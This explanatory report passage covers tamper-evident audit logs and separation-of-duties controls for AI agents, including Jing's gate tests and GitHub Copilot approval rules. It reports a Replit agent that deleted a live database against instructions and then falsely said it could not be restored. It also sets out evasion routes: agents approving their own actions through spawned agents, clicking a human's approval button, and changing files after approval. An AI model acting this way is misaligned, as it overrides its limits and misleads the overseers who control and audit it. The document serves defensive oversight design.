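The company chooses what goes into `params`. Sahu advises recording hashes and identifiers instead of message texts or personal data, because auditors outside the company may keep receipts for years. An investigator who suspects a particular account can hash its number and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. The ordinary code that controls the agent's access to its tools is meant to do the signing, so the agent never holds the key.

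If an outsider changes the sum to €1,840, the signature no longer matches. To detect this, the checker needs the signer's public key from a source other than the receipt. Otherwise a forger could sign a false receipt with a new key and enclose the matching public key. Farley calls such a signature "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance.

Signing each receipt separately does not reveal whether any are missing. In an example from PunkGo, which makes a logging tool for agents, an agent performs 47 actions but the auditor sees only 45 receipts. All 45 pass the signature check, and the auditor cannot tell that somebody deleted two.

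### Chaining five records

A hash chain makes each record depend on all the earlier ones. The signer joins the previous hash to the new record and hashes the two together:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || m_i)
```

Here `m_i` is record number *i*, `||` joins two pieces of data end to end, and `H` is a hash function such as SHA-256. The chain begins with a fixed value, `h_0`. Each later hash depends on the one before it, so the last hash is a fingerprint of the whole log.

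Suppose the purchasing agent's log has five records. A week later, someone changes the account number in record 3 from the fraudster's (ending in 7714) to the supplier's (ending in 2093). The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Content | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:58, agent starts Maya's invoice task | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:00, sub-agent finishes the supplier lookup | a05b | a05b |
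| 3 | 14:02, agent orders €18,400 to the account ending in **7714** (changed to **2093**) | 19d4 | e6f2 |
| 4 | 14:02, payment service accepts the order | c83a | 4b90 |
| 5 | 14:03, agent tells Maya that it has paid | 52f7 | d1c6 |

If the editor changes only the text, a checker who recomputes the third hash gets e6f2 and finds 19d4 in the log. If the editor replaces that hash too, the mismatch moves to record 4. To hide the change, the editor has to replace the last three hashes, which is easy because computing them requires no secret.

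Someone without the signing key can't change a log entry and produce a valid signature for the new version. In Sahu's format, each signature also covers the hash of the previous line. One of the draft's test cases changes the user's name in the first of two receipts from "alice" to "mallory". A correct checker must report a bad signature on line 1 and a broken link on line 2.

But the company has the key, so it can change record 3, recompute the three hashes, sign records 3 to 5 again and hand over a log that passes every check. Only the original last hash, 52f7, would expose the change, and the company can delete that hash. Sahu acknowledges that nothing in the draft detects such a rewrite.

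A chain also doesn't protect its last records from deletion. If someone removes records 4 and 5 from a chain of five, the first three still form a valid chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) reports 2,000 trials that each deleted one record at random. A bare chain revealed 88.2% of the deletions, and all the misses were deletions of the last record. The percentage mostly reflects the length of the test logs. A random deletion hits the last of *n* records with probability 1/*n*, so a miss rate of 11.8% suggests logs of eight or nine records. In a log of 10,000 records the miss rate would be close to zero, but the last record would still be unprotected, and people don't delete records at random. Farley observes that the receipt an operator would most like to hide is usually the most recent.

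When Tallam added a signed statement of the chain's latest hash, the detection rate rose to 100%.

### Leaving checkpoints with someone else

Such a statement, called a checkpoint, identifies the log and gives the number of records and the latest hash, with the operator's signature. If the company's outside accountant has a checkpoint showing five records and the hash 52f7, the company can no longer present a log that ends in d1c6 or one that stops at record 3. The accountant learns nothing about the payments from the hash and only has to store a few dozen bytes.

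A checkpoint, like the hash of a single record, only helps if it is stored where the company cannot reach it. Farley warns that whoever deletes the receipts can also delete a checkpoint stored beside them.

Whoever holds the key can rewrite a record unnoticed until the next checkpoint. If the company's agents write 40 records a minute and the company lodges a checkpoint every 15 minutes, 40 × 15 = 600 records can be rewritten this way just before each checkpoint. With a checkpoint every minute, the maximum is 40.

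How much the gap between checkpoints matters depends on when someone first has a motive to rewrite the log. If the company lodged checkpoints at 14:00 and 14:15, an intruder who diverted the payment at 14:02 has 13 minutes to alter the log before the next checkpoint. The company only learns of the problem from the supplier a week later, when it is too late to change the record unnoticed. However, the 14:15 checkpoint locks in whatever the log contained at that time, including anything that was false from the start.

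Checkpoints also help date records. The time in a receipt comes from the signer's own clock, and Sahu warns against relying on that time where an adversary controls the machine. If the accountant receives a checkpoint at 14:15, the records it covers must have existed by then. Specialised timestamping services provide signed evidence of the same kind.

A company could stop sending checkpoints while it rewrites part of its log. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that someone has to watch for these delays. An accountant who expects a checkpoint every 15 minutes and asks about any that are missing would be enough.

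Two parties to a possible dispute can also safeguard each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that regularly exchange their latest hashes and enter them in their own logs. If the payment service had recorded the company's latest hash shortly after 14:02, the company would need the payment service's help to rewrite the order, and the payment service would be unlikely to help a company that wants to blame it.

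### Changing the key after every record

Suppose an intruder takes over the logging machine at 14:05 and copies its signing key. With an ordinary key, the intruder can alter and re-sign every record made since the last checkpoint. In 1997 Bellare and Yee coined the term "forward integrity" for a stronger guarantee, that an intruder cannot alter records made before the break-in without being detected.

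Schneier and Kelsey, who published the journal version of their scheme in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), achieve this by changing the key after every record. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a first key, `A_1`. For each record, the logging machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code over the latest hash in the chain. It then derives the next key by hashing the current one, and erases the old key:

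```
code_i  = MAC(A_i, h_i)
A_(i+1) = H("Increment Hash" || A_i)
```

At 14:05, after five records, the intruder finds only `A_6`. Because the hash function cannot be reversed, the intruder cannot recover `A_3` to compute a valid code for an altered record 3. The intruder can delete records 4 and 5, but cannot write valid replacements without `A_4` and `A_5`. The trusted machine still has `A_1`, from which it can derive every later key and check the whole log. When the logging machine closes a log properly, it writes a final entry and erases the last key, so a log without this entry looks suspicious.

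Schneier and Kelsey stress that nothing can protect log entries written after a break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes.

This protects an honest company from a later intruder, but it protects the payment service much less. The company's machine had `A_1` at the start, so a dishonest company could have kept a copy and recomputed every key. The trusted machine that checks the codes could also forge them, because it shares the secret used to make them. Later schemes avoid this second problem by using signatures that anyone can check. Crosby and Wallach treat the logger as untrusted from the beginning, rather than assuming it is honest until some moment of failure.

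### Proving one record among a million

To check record 3 against a later checkpoint, the accountant needs that record and all the records after it, since each contributes to the final hash. This is slow for a large log, and it shows the accountant many payments unrelated to the dispute.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The company hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. The checkpoint then contains the root. With three more records, Maya's log would form this tree:

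```
                    root
              /              \
          H(1-4)            H(5-8)
         /      \          /      \
     H(1-2)   H(3-4)   H(5-6)   H(7-8)
      /  \     /  \     /  \     /  \
     1    2   3    4   5    6   7    8
```

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the company gives the accountant the record and three hashes: those of record 4, of records 1 and 2, and of records 5 to 8. The accountant hashes record 3 and combines the result with the hash of record 4. Combining that with the hash of records 1 and 2 gives the hash of the left half of the tree, and combining that with the hash of records 5 to 8 gives the root. If the root matches the checkpoint, record 3 was in the log in exactly this form, and the accountant has confirmed this without seeing the other seven records.

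Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records needs a proof of 20 hashes, which takes up 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. Crosby and Wallach tested their own version on a log of 80 million events and needed 3 KB to prove that an event was present, while a classic hash chain might need 800 MB.

### Proving that a log has only grown

An inclusion proof covers only one checkpoint. The company could give valid proofs that the fraudster's account was in Monday's tree and that the supplier's account was in Tuesday's. So the accountant also needs to know that Tuesday's tree contains everything from Monday's, unchanged and in the same order.

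Crosby and Wallach showed a short way to prove this, which they called an incremental proof and most people now call a consistency proof. Suppose the accountant's Monday checkpoint covers records 1 to 4, so its root is the hash H(1-4) in the tree above. On Tuesday the company presents a new root for eight records, together with the hash H(5-8). The accountant combines Monday's root with H(5-8) and checks whether the result matches Tuesday's root. If the company had changed record 3 overnight, the left half of its new tree would have a different hash, so the result wouldn't match. When the old log doesn't fill exactly half of the new tree, the company supplies a few more hashes, but the proof is still short.

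The accountant can then discard Monday's checkpoint, because Tuesday's covers the same history. Keeping such a log takes little computing power, even on older hardware. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on one processor core, more than 2,600 times the example's rate of 40 records a minute.

These proofs reveal tampering only if somebody asks for them, as Crosby and Wallach point out. Their design needs at least one honest auditor, and whoever submits a record must immediately pass the resulting checkpoint to the auditors. Otherwise, the submitter could later help the operator rewrite the record.

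### Different histories for different readers

A dishonest company could keep two logs, showing the bank one that contains the fraudster's account and the payment service another that contains the supplier's. Each log would have its own valid signatures, checkpoints and consistency proofs, so the bank and the payment service would notice nothing wrong unless they compared checkpoints. If both checkpoints cover eight records but have different roots, the company's signatures on them prove that it kept two logs.

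Readers can compare checkpoints directly or rely on a witness, an independent party that remembers the last checkpoint it saw from a log. The witness countersigns a new checkpoint only after checking a consistency proof between the two. If the bank and the payment service both insist on the same witness's signature, the company cannot maintain two histories unless the witness helps it. With several witnesses, the company would have to corrupt more of them.

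Certificate Transparency is a working precedent. When a browser opens a bank's website, it relies on a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that the site's encryption key belongs to the bank. If an authority issues such a certificate to an impostor, the bank may never find out. Certificate Transparency therefore puts certificates into public logs, where website owners can look for ones they never requested. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, notes that Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees as Crosby and Wallach describe them. PunkGo, whose own tool follows the same design, reports that the system has run worldwide since 2013, that browsers enforce it, and that people can now detect rogue certificates within hours rather than years.

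Logs of agents' actions lack some of the conditions that help Certificate Transparency succeed. Certificates are public, and website owners have an obvious reason to search the logs for their own names. A company's payment records are private and may interest nobody until something goes wrong. Browsers also give certificate authorities a strong incentive to log certificates. Under a comparable rule for agents, the payment service would refuse any order that arrives without proof of a log entry.

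PunkGo also overstates what these logs can do when it says they prove "completeness". A consistency proof only shows that nothing has disappeared since an earlier checkpoint, and it can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. Detecting missing final records depends on the checkpoint, though PunkGo presents it as an advantage of Merkle trees over hash chains. In Tallam's trials, a plain hash chain did just as well once it had a checkpoint. With Merkle trees, the checks take much less work and reveal less of the log.

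### What the 2026 receipt drafts include and disclaim

Farley and Sahu published the current versions of their formats in August 2026 as Internet-Drafts, which are proposals and not standards. Sahu cites seven other drafts with similar aims. Farley's and Sahu's organisations already make software that uses their formats. Farley lists eleven implementations, but eight are from Farley's own projects, and the other three, from Microsoft, AWS and Sigstore, do not sign receipts themselves.

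Sahu's receipt describes an action and its outcome, while Farley's main type of receipt describes a decision about whether to allow an action. This second type records the tool, the decision ("allow", "deny", "rate_limit" or "require_approval"), the time and the signer, and can include a hash of the policy in force. If the company publishes its policy file, an investigator can recompute the hash and see whether the rule on payments above €10,000 applied at 14:02. Farley forbids raw tool arguments in receipts, so the account number could appear only through a hash of the request, and someone would have to keep the request itself to compare it with that hash.

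An "allow" receipt does not show that the payment went through. Farley thinks people often assume it does, and asks for a second receipt after the action. An investigator who found only the first receipt could not rule out that the payment service had rejected the order.

Neither draft protects against a stolen key, and neither specifies where to lodge the checkpoints that would reveal missing final records. They also disclaim the following:

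- **Unrecorded actions.** Sahu says that the format can support the claim that nobody has altered the log, but not that it lists everything the agent did.
- **Names.** Sahu treats the agent and user in a receipt as the signer's own assertion unless an external identity system backs them up. The delegated tokens of the previous section could do this.
- **Several histories.** Farley leaves the detection of divergent logs to witnesses or to comparison among readers.

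Sahu also assumes that only one program writes to each log, so a company that runs ten copies of its purchasing agent would probably need ten chains, each with its own checkpoint.

The formats are not interchangeable. Two programs can write the same data with different spacing or in a different order, which changes the hash. Farley converts each receipt to a standard layout before hashing it, whereas Sahu hashes the previous line exactly as the signer sent it. An auditor who receives logs from two vendors may therefore need two checking programs.

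### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined most of these techniques in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code and measured the result. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and stores eight kinds of information:

| Field | In the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Intent | The payment that the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | Which rules the system checked, and the result |
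| Human approval | Who approved the payment, when, and what the approver saw |
| Execution | The order that actually went to the payment service |
| Effects | The payment service's answer |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the documents and tool results the agent used |
| Code provenance | The versions of the agent and its tools |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent passed on the task, and with what authority |

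Context provenance records where an agent's information came from, which identity systems do not. If the recorder had captured the sub-agent's sources, an investigator could trace the account number to the forged email. The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it.

The recorder chains the events and groups them into batches, by default of 100. It builds a Merkle tree over each batch and hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's result:

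```
R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))
```

`M_t` is the Merkle root of batch *t*, and `R_t` is the checkpoint. The recorder then publishes `R_t`, but no event content, on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain and anyone can read. All readers see the same series of checkpoints, so the company cannot secretly show them different histories. Readers need to know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the company, since it could otherwise publish a second series under another account.

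Signing the logs adds little time or storage. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and 512 bytes instead of 272. These figures are totals, although Bindschaedler and colleagues describe 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as what the system adds. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close a batch and sign a blockchain transaction, but even that delay would hardly matter for a payment.

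They estimate that publishing the checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These figures combine measurements from a test network with assumed fees. At 40 records a minute, Maya's company would fill a batch every two and a half minutes and pay about $1.32 a day on the cheaper network. At most 100 records would be exposed at a time, instead of 600.

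To test detection, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, including the last two. Plain logging revealed none of the changes.

| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second, rebuilt history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

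The hash chain scored 90% because it missed one of the ten positions, the final event. The first three rows describe someone who damages a log without rebuilding it. The last row matters most in a dispute with the operator, because a company with its own keys would rebuild the whole log, and only the published checkpoints revealed that.

The researchers did not compare their system with cheaper ways of recording checkpoints, such as timestamping services. They say these may be the better choice when the parties have agreed in advance on someone to trust. Maya's employer and its payment service could name a witness in their contract, so they would gain little from a blockchain. A blockchain makes more sense for agents from companies that have never dealt with each other.

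Much of the practical benefit to an investigator may come from the log's structured fields rather than its cryptography. In one test, a text search of the plain log for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the structured log returned only the right event. The researchers caution that the difference partly reflects the search method, and that they wrote the incidents and the questions themselves.

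Publishing checkpoints does not preserve the records. If the company loses the only copy of its log, the blockchain proves that a log existed but cannot restore its contents. A company that wants to use its log in a dispute therefore still needs ordinary backups, preferably on write-once storage.

### How each construction holds up

The table's columns from alteration to reordering assume an editor who does not have the signing key. The last column shows what protection remains when the editor has the key, as a dishonest operator would.

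| Construction | Alteration | Deletion from the middle | Truncation at the end | Reordering | Key theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Blocked while the store works correctly | Blocked, likewise | Blocked, likewise | Blocked, likewise | No signing key to steal, but readers must trust whoever runs the store |
| Separately signed records | Detected | Missed unless the records have signed numbers | Missed | Missed unless the records have signed numbers or times | No protection |
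| Hash chain without signatures | Missed if the editor recomputes the chain | Missed, likewise | Missed | Missed, likewise | No key involved |
| Signed hash chain | Detected | Detected | Missed | Detected | No protection |
| Chain with a new key for every record | Detected | Detected | Detected if the closing entry is missing | Detected | Records from before the theft stay protected, unless someone kept the old keys |
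| Signed chain with outside checkpoints | Detected | Detected | Detected back to the last checkpoint | Detected | Records up to the last checkpoint stay protected |
| Merkle log with consistency proofs and witnesses | Detected | Detected | Detected back to the last checkpoint | Detected | As above, and the thief cannot show readers different histories without the witnesses' help |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Detected | Detected | Detected back to the last published checkpoint | Detected | Records up to the last published checkpoint stay protected |

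## The case for forbidding an agent to approve its own actions

If the purchasing agent approves its own €18,400 payment at 14:02, a signed log with outside checkpoints will preserve the record of that approval. But nobody else will have reviewed the payment, and the money will be gone by the time an investigator reads the log.

Some specialists therefore want a rule that takes effect before the payment. Whoever proposes a sensitive action must never be the one who approves it. Accountants call this separation of duties. (Sion and April's principle of "no self-certification" also rules out an agent's own tests and reports as sufficient proof that its work is acceptable.)

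### From bookkeeping to access control

Jing (2026) notes in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* that the rule comes from accounting and is centuries older than computing. One employee writes a cheque and another signs it, so neither can pay a friend alone. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included a version of the rule among their principles for protecting information in computers. They argued that a lock that requires two keys is safer than a lock with one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

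David Clark and David Wilson introduced the accountants' version of this rule to computer security in 1987. A computer can't directly check whether a delivery has arrived, so its records may not match the facts. Clark and Wilson proposed splitting each operation into steps and having a different person carry out each one.

People soon disagreed about how strictly a company has to divide its staff. In *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), Nash and Poland discuss a purchasing department much like Maya's. A clerk enters an invoice, a purchasing officer checks it against the delivery and the agreed price, and a supervisor authorizes the payment. Under static separation, each employee may do only one of these jobs. Nash and Poland thought this unrealistic, because an officer with nothing to do will help the clerks with a backlog. But in a well-run department, an officer who entered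 an invoice never verifies that same invoice. Their dynamic rule therefore lets someone carry out a step on an invoice only if they have permission for that kind of step and have done no other step on that invoice.

Ferraiolo and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard*, wrote both kinds of separation into role-based access control, where people receive permissions through their job roles. Their static rule consists of a set of roles `rs` and a number `n` of at least 2:

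```
no user may hold n or more of the roles in rs
```

If a purchasing process has four roles and `n = 3`, nobody may hold three of them. The dynamic rule lets people hold conflicting roles but not use them in the same session. For example, a cashier who is also a cashier supervisor has to close the cash drawer before acting as supervisor.

Nash and Poland's rule is more useful for agents than the formal definition in the proposed standard. That definition applies to one session at a time, so it wouldn't stop someone from entering an invoice in one session and approving it in the next. An agent can open a new session in a fraction of a second. Ferraiolo and colleagues mention that a "user" could be an autonomous agent, but for simplicity they limit the term to human beings.

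### Why the rule catches mistakes as well as fraud

A dishonest clerk who can't pay an invoice alone needs an accomplice, and asking a colleague to help with a fraud is risky. Ferraiolo and colleagues write that separation of duties aims to make both fraud and major errors impossible without deliberate collusion. This seems too strong for errors, since two tired employees can easily overlook the same wrong digit without any agreement between them.

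A second look still helps if it is likely to catch what the first one missed. Suppose the purchasing agent uses the wrong account in one payment out of 200, and an approver misses one in ten of those mistakes. Then one payment in 2,000 goes to the wrong account. But this only works if the approver has another source, such as the company's verified supplier list or a phone number already on file. An approver who opens the same forged email will find the same account number and probably approve the payment.

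An agent that approves its own payment is in that position even if it is perfectly honest, because it consults the same email with the same model. (A different model may share some of its errors.)

### Conditions that a program can check

Suppose Maya's company adds an approval system that the agent can't write to, and that Daniel, a finance manager, approves large payments. The agent submits its payment order at 14:02, and Daniel approves it at 14:10. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides for people who program agents, proposes an approval record with these fields:

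```json
{
  "intent_sha256": "hash-of-the-payment-order",
  "approver": "daniel",
  "issued_at": "2026-03-04T14:10:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-03-04T14:25:00Z",
  "nonce": "random-number-for-this-approval"
}
```

The hash, or digest, identifies the exact order that Daniel saw, and the nonce is a number that the system accepts only once. A policy gate, which is ordinary code outside the model, then releases the payment only if all of the following hold:

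```
controller(proposer) != controller(approver)
may_approve(approver, order)
approved_hash == H(order about to run)
now < expires_at
nonce is unused (the gate now marks it as used)
```

| Condition | How Maya's invoice meets it | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Different controllers | Maya directs the agent, and she cannot direct Daniel | The agent starts a second agent, which approves the payment |
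| The approver had authority | Company policy lets Daniel approve payments of this size | A trainee clicks Approve |
| The approved order is the one about to run | The sum, payee and account are the same as at 14:10 | Someone has since changed the account number |
| The approval has not expired | The order goes out before 14:25 | The agent keeps the approval until the next day |
| The approval is unused | This is the first order under it | The agent gets no reply, sends the order again and would pay twice |

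The gate has to check the nonce and mark it as used in a single step. If two copies of the order arrive together and the gate checks both before marking either, the supplier gets paid twice, for a total of €36,800.

Even a recent approval can be out of date. The UT Austin slides recommend listing the facts the approver relied on and rechecking them immediately before the action. For the invoice, these might be that nobody has paid it yet and that the supplier is still on the approved list. This check would have stopped the bank transfer in Deng and colleagues' tests, which went through even though another payment had used up the required reserve.

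The money can still go to the fraudster even if all five conditions hold. If the agent's order already contains the account ending in 7714 and Daniel approves it without looking at the supplier list, the gate will release the payment as approved. The conditions guarantee that somebody else had a chance to stop the payment, but not that this person checked it carefully.

### Different names, same controller

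The first condition is the hardest to check. A simpler gate would just compare the names of the proposer and the approver. Suppose the purchasing agent starts a second agent to approve the payment, so that the gate sees these names:

```
proposer: spiffe://company.example/agents/purchasing
approver: spiffe://company.example/agents/payment-check
```

The check passes because the two agents have different names and genuine credentials. But the purchasing agent started payment-check, wrote its instructions and chose which documents to show it. It could tell payment-check that someone had already verified the account, or tell it to approve. Jing quotes a warning from Kovrr, a risk-analysis company, that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through each other.

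The gate therefore has to compare controllers. An identity's controller is whoever can direct or reconfigure it, for example by changing its instructions or using its key. A delegation chain would link payment-check to the purchasing agent, because payment-check's token would list the purchasing agent as an earlier actor. The chain wouldn't reveal shared control if an engineer had set up both agents separately and could rewrite the instructions of either. To detect that kind of control, the company needs a record of who administers each agent, and the gate has to check it.

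Maya, Daniel and all the agents ultimately answer to the same chief executive, so the company has to decide how far up to check for shared control. For an ordinary invoice, it might be enough that nobody below the finance director can direct both sides. If the finance director's own firm sent the invoice, the approver should be someone outside the director's control.

The purchasing agent may also be able to act as Daniel. If it runs on a computer where he is logged in to the approval system, it can click the button itself, and the record will show a proper approval by a manager. A prompt on Daniel's phone or a hardware key he has to touch would prevent this, provided the agent can't reach either.

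### Changing the account number after approval

Suppose the agent's order had the supplier's correct account, ending in 2093. Daniel checks the account against the supplier list and approves the order at 14:10. At 14:12, someone changes the account to the one ending in 7714.

If Daniel's approval refers only to the invoice number and the sum, it still appears to cover the order, so the gate releases the payment and the log records that Daniel approved it. If the approval contains a hash of the whole order, the gate blocks the payment.

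The approval screen matters as much as the hash. If the agent writes the summary Daniel reads, it can show him 2093 while the hash covers an order to 7714. The approval system should therefore generate its display from the same data it hashes.

Decades ago, banks found a way to stop one person from both entering and approving a payment. Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a sealed hand-held device of which several thousand were in use by 1990. A clerk typed in a payment instruction, and two officers from separate teams confirmed it on the device's own screen. The device then computed an eight-digit code from the instruction and a secret key. The receiving bank had the same key, so it could recompute the code and detect a change to any significant detail. Managers chose the authorizing officers each day, which made it harder to arrange a fraud in advance.

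Nash and Poland also suggest how software can handle legitimate changes. Each invoice has a label that records who did each step. If someone corrects the account number, the system resets the steps that depended on it, and people have to redo them. Daniel would then receive the corrected order for a new approval.

### Jing's tests of a system with four roles

Jing, an independent researcher, built a system on these lines for agents that run commands and change files, and measured how well it worked. It divides the work among four roles:

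- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate answers "allow", "ask" or "deny" according to 17 fixed rules.
- The executor checks the approval again and carries out the action.
- The auditor regularly reviews the record of all this.

If the gate returns "ask", a person has to approve the action, and no response counts as refusal. Jing assumes that the agent itself is the attacker, perhaps because a malicious document has taken it over. The agent can propose anything, but it can't edit the gate, the rules or the record.

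Jing tested eight versions of the system, from direct execution without any checks to the full design, on 313 cases. The cases were 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a forbidden operation past the gate in disguise, 31 attacks on the approvals themselves and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rule file. Of the 122 disguised operations, 117 could have run, and the main measure is the share of those 117 that got through.

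| Version | Disguised attacks that got through | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple gate that examines the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, and the executor checks the file's hash | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Separation of duties accounts for only part of the fall from 98.3% to 7.7%. A simple gate stopped 64 of the 117 attacks, and the full design stopped another 15. The sandbox, which limits what a program can change on the computer regardless of what the gate decides, stopped another 27. Jing warns against crediting the architecture for attacks that the sandbox stopped.

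We can also learn very little from these percentages about the value of an approver like Daniel. Whenever the gate returned "ask", Jing counted the action as carried out, pessimistically assuming the agent would approve its own request. The 7.7% therefore estimates what gets through when no independent person answers. A careful approver might stop more, but Jing didn't test that.

Jing's first version checked a hash of the agent's description of an action, but not of the file that would run. Jing tested seven variants of an attack that changed the file after approval, and two of them deleted a decoy file. After Jing corrected the flaw, none of the seven ran. Across all 31 attacks on approvals, the executor's check of the file raised the share of blocked changes from 61.3% to 90.3%.

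An early version also accepted some approvals more than once, blocking only 77.8% of attempts to reuse one. It blocked all of them once approvals became single-use. Jing found both flaws by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them. The reuse flaw was particularly hard to notice because it looked like a passed test in the results.

#### Instructions to seek approval

Telling an agent to ask first can fail, as it did for the company SaaStr in July 2025, according to UT Austin's slides. SaaStr's agent on Replit, a programming platform, had been told repeatedly not to change anything, but it erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data, which was false. That ban on changes existed only in the agent's instructions, while its credentials gave it full access to the live database.

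Jing tested this approach on three models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Jing told each model to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had it decide 150 cases five times each. Together the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations (349 of 447 usable answers) and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

Jing's headline results count a request for confirmation as permission, which makes the models look more permissive than they were. GPT-6 Astra is recorded as permitting every disguised attack, but across all its cases it asked for confirmation 32.7% of the time. A person answering those requests would presumably have stopped some of the operations. The models were also inconsistent, whereas a fixed rule in a policy gate gives the same answer every time. Even at the setting that should make answers most repeatable, all five answers to a case agreed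 only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

#### The cost in refused tasks, and the limits of the study

The complete system refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. The raw figure was 20.4%, but five of those refusals came from an error in Jing's model of the sandbox. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The gate refused none of the 54 tasks; the six refusals occurred because the sandbox allowed changes in a smaller area than the gate did. A company could probably reduce such refusals by making both allow changes in the same area.

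The 7.7% also comes from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and five of those had an effect, which is 7.6%. The two rates agree partly by coincidence, because the model had predicted that five other attacks would have an effect. Most of the five that did limited damage, but one deleted a file outside the permitted area without warning. In a separate comparison of 88 attacks, removing the real sandbox let 45 more through, so the sandbox's contribution is well established.

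Jing left collusion between agents out of scope, so the study doesn't test whether one agent could start another to approve its work, which is probably the most obvious way around the rule. The study covers a single Windows computer, and Jing wrote both the system and the attacks. However, Jing fixed the test cases before running any version, which limits the opportunity to tailor them. Where a person can grant the agent wider access on request, the agent may be able to persuade that person to do so. Jing calls this a real weakness but did not measure it.

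### ContextNest, AllPath and GitHub

Some systems already enforce parts of the rule. ContextNest (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) manages the documents that a company's agents consult, such as policies and price lists. Someone other than the author must approve each new version of a document before agents may use it, even if the author has permission to review other documents in the same folder. Every change to a document's status has to go through the interface that runs this check, so nobody can avoid it by using a different program.

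The best defence Maya's company had against the forged email was to take account numbers from a verified supplier list. That defence would fail if the sub-agent could add the fraudster's account to the list and publish the change itself. ContextNest's rule would protect the company at this earlier point by requiring someone else to approve the new account first.

The rule is off by default, though, so new documents are available to agents as soon as someone creates them. This default suits people who work alone. The check compares identities, typically email addresses, so one person with two addresses could presumably pass it. Sulpovar and colleagues leave protection against impersonation to other systems and don't attempt to control agents' actions.

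AllPath is a trading agent that reviews its day every night and proposes changes to its strategies. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes several weeks of operation with live prices and simulated money. The agent may propose new trading rules but can't approve them, and it has no control at all over two fields in each strategy file. One determines whether a trade needs human approval, and the other whether the strategy is active. The agent can therefore suggest selling a share earlier, but it can't give itself permission to trade without asking. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be a €10,000 limit that it can read but not change.

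Zhang's approvals resemble the UT Austin design. A link in a notification lets the operator approve one proposal within 24 hours, and it stops working after the first use, even if the change then fails. Before applying a change, the system checks that the strategy file is byte-for-byte identical to the one the agent started from. Without this check, approving an old proposal could silently undo a newer change. A reviewer found this flaw before release, when it would have reversed a tightened loss limit.

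Zhang also tried relaxing the rule. For two and a half weeks, every change from the nightly review waited for the operator, who approved four and rejected two. Both rejected proposals had passed all the automatic checks, but the operator disagreed with the agent about where semiconductor shares were heading. For the next five weeks, changes took effect automatically once they had passed the checks, which rejected none of the 56. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added in this way, after a median of eight days.

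Zhang points out that a removed rule wasn't necessarily a bad one, and the operator is also the paper's first author. Still, the results suggest that automatic checks and a human approver catch different problems. The checks can confirm that a proposal is complete and within limits, but a person has to judge whether it is a good idea.

GitHub, where many companies keep their program code, has rules of this kind for its own agent, Copilot. When a developer asks Copilot to write a change, the result becomes a pull request, a proposal that others review before it enters the main code. Many projects require a certain number of approvals. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that the approval of the developer who asked for the change doesn't count towards that number, so another person has to approve it. The rule treats the developer and Copilot as one party, as the condition about controllers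 requires. In the same way, Maya couldn't approve a payment that she had told the agent to make.

Since September 2026, projects have been able to count Copilot's approval towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is a preview and is off by default. If someone adds code after Copilot has approved, the approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would. But if Copilot approves a change it also wrote, the proposer and the approver have the same controller.

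### Delay and small teams

Human approval is slow. Zhang's operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on a proposal, and as long as 80.7 hours over a weekend, whereas automatic changes took effect within about two minutes. By default, GitHub doesn't run the automated workflows that test Copilot's code until a person approves them, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. This delays the test results, so administrators have been able to switch the requirement off since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

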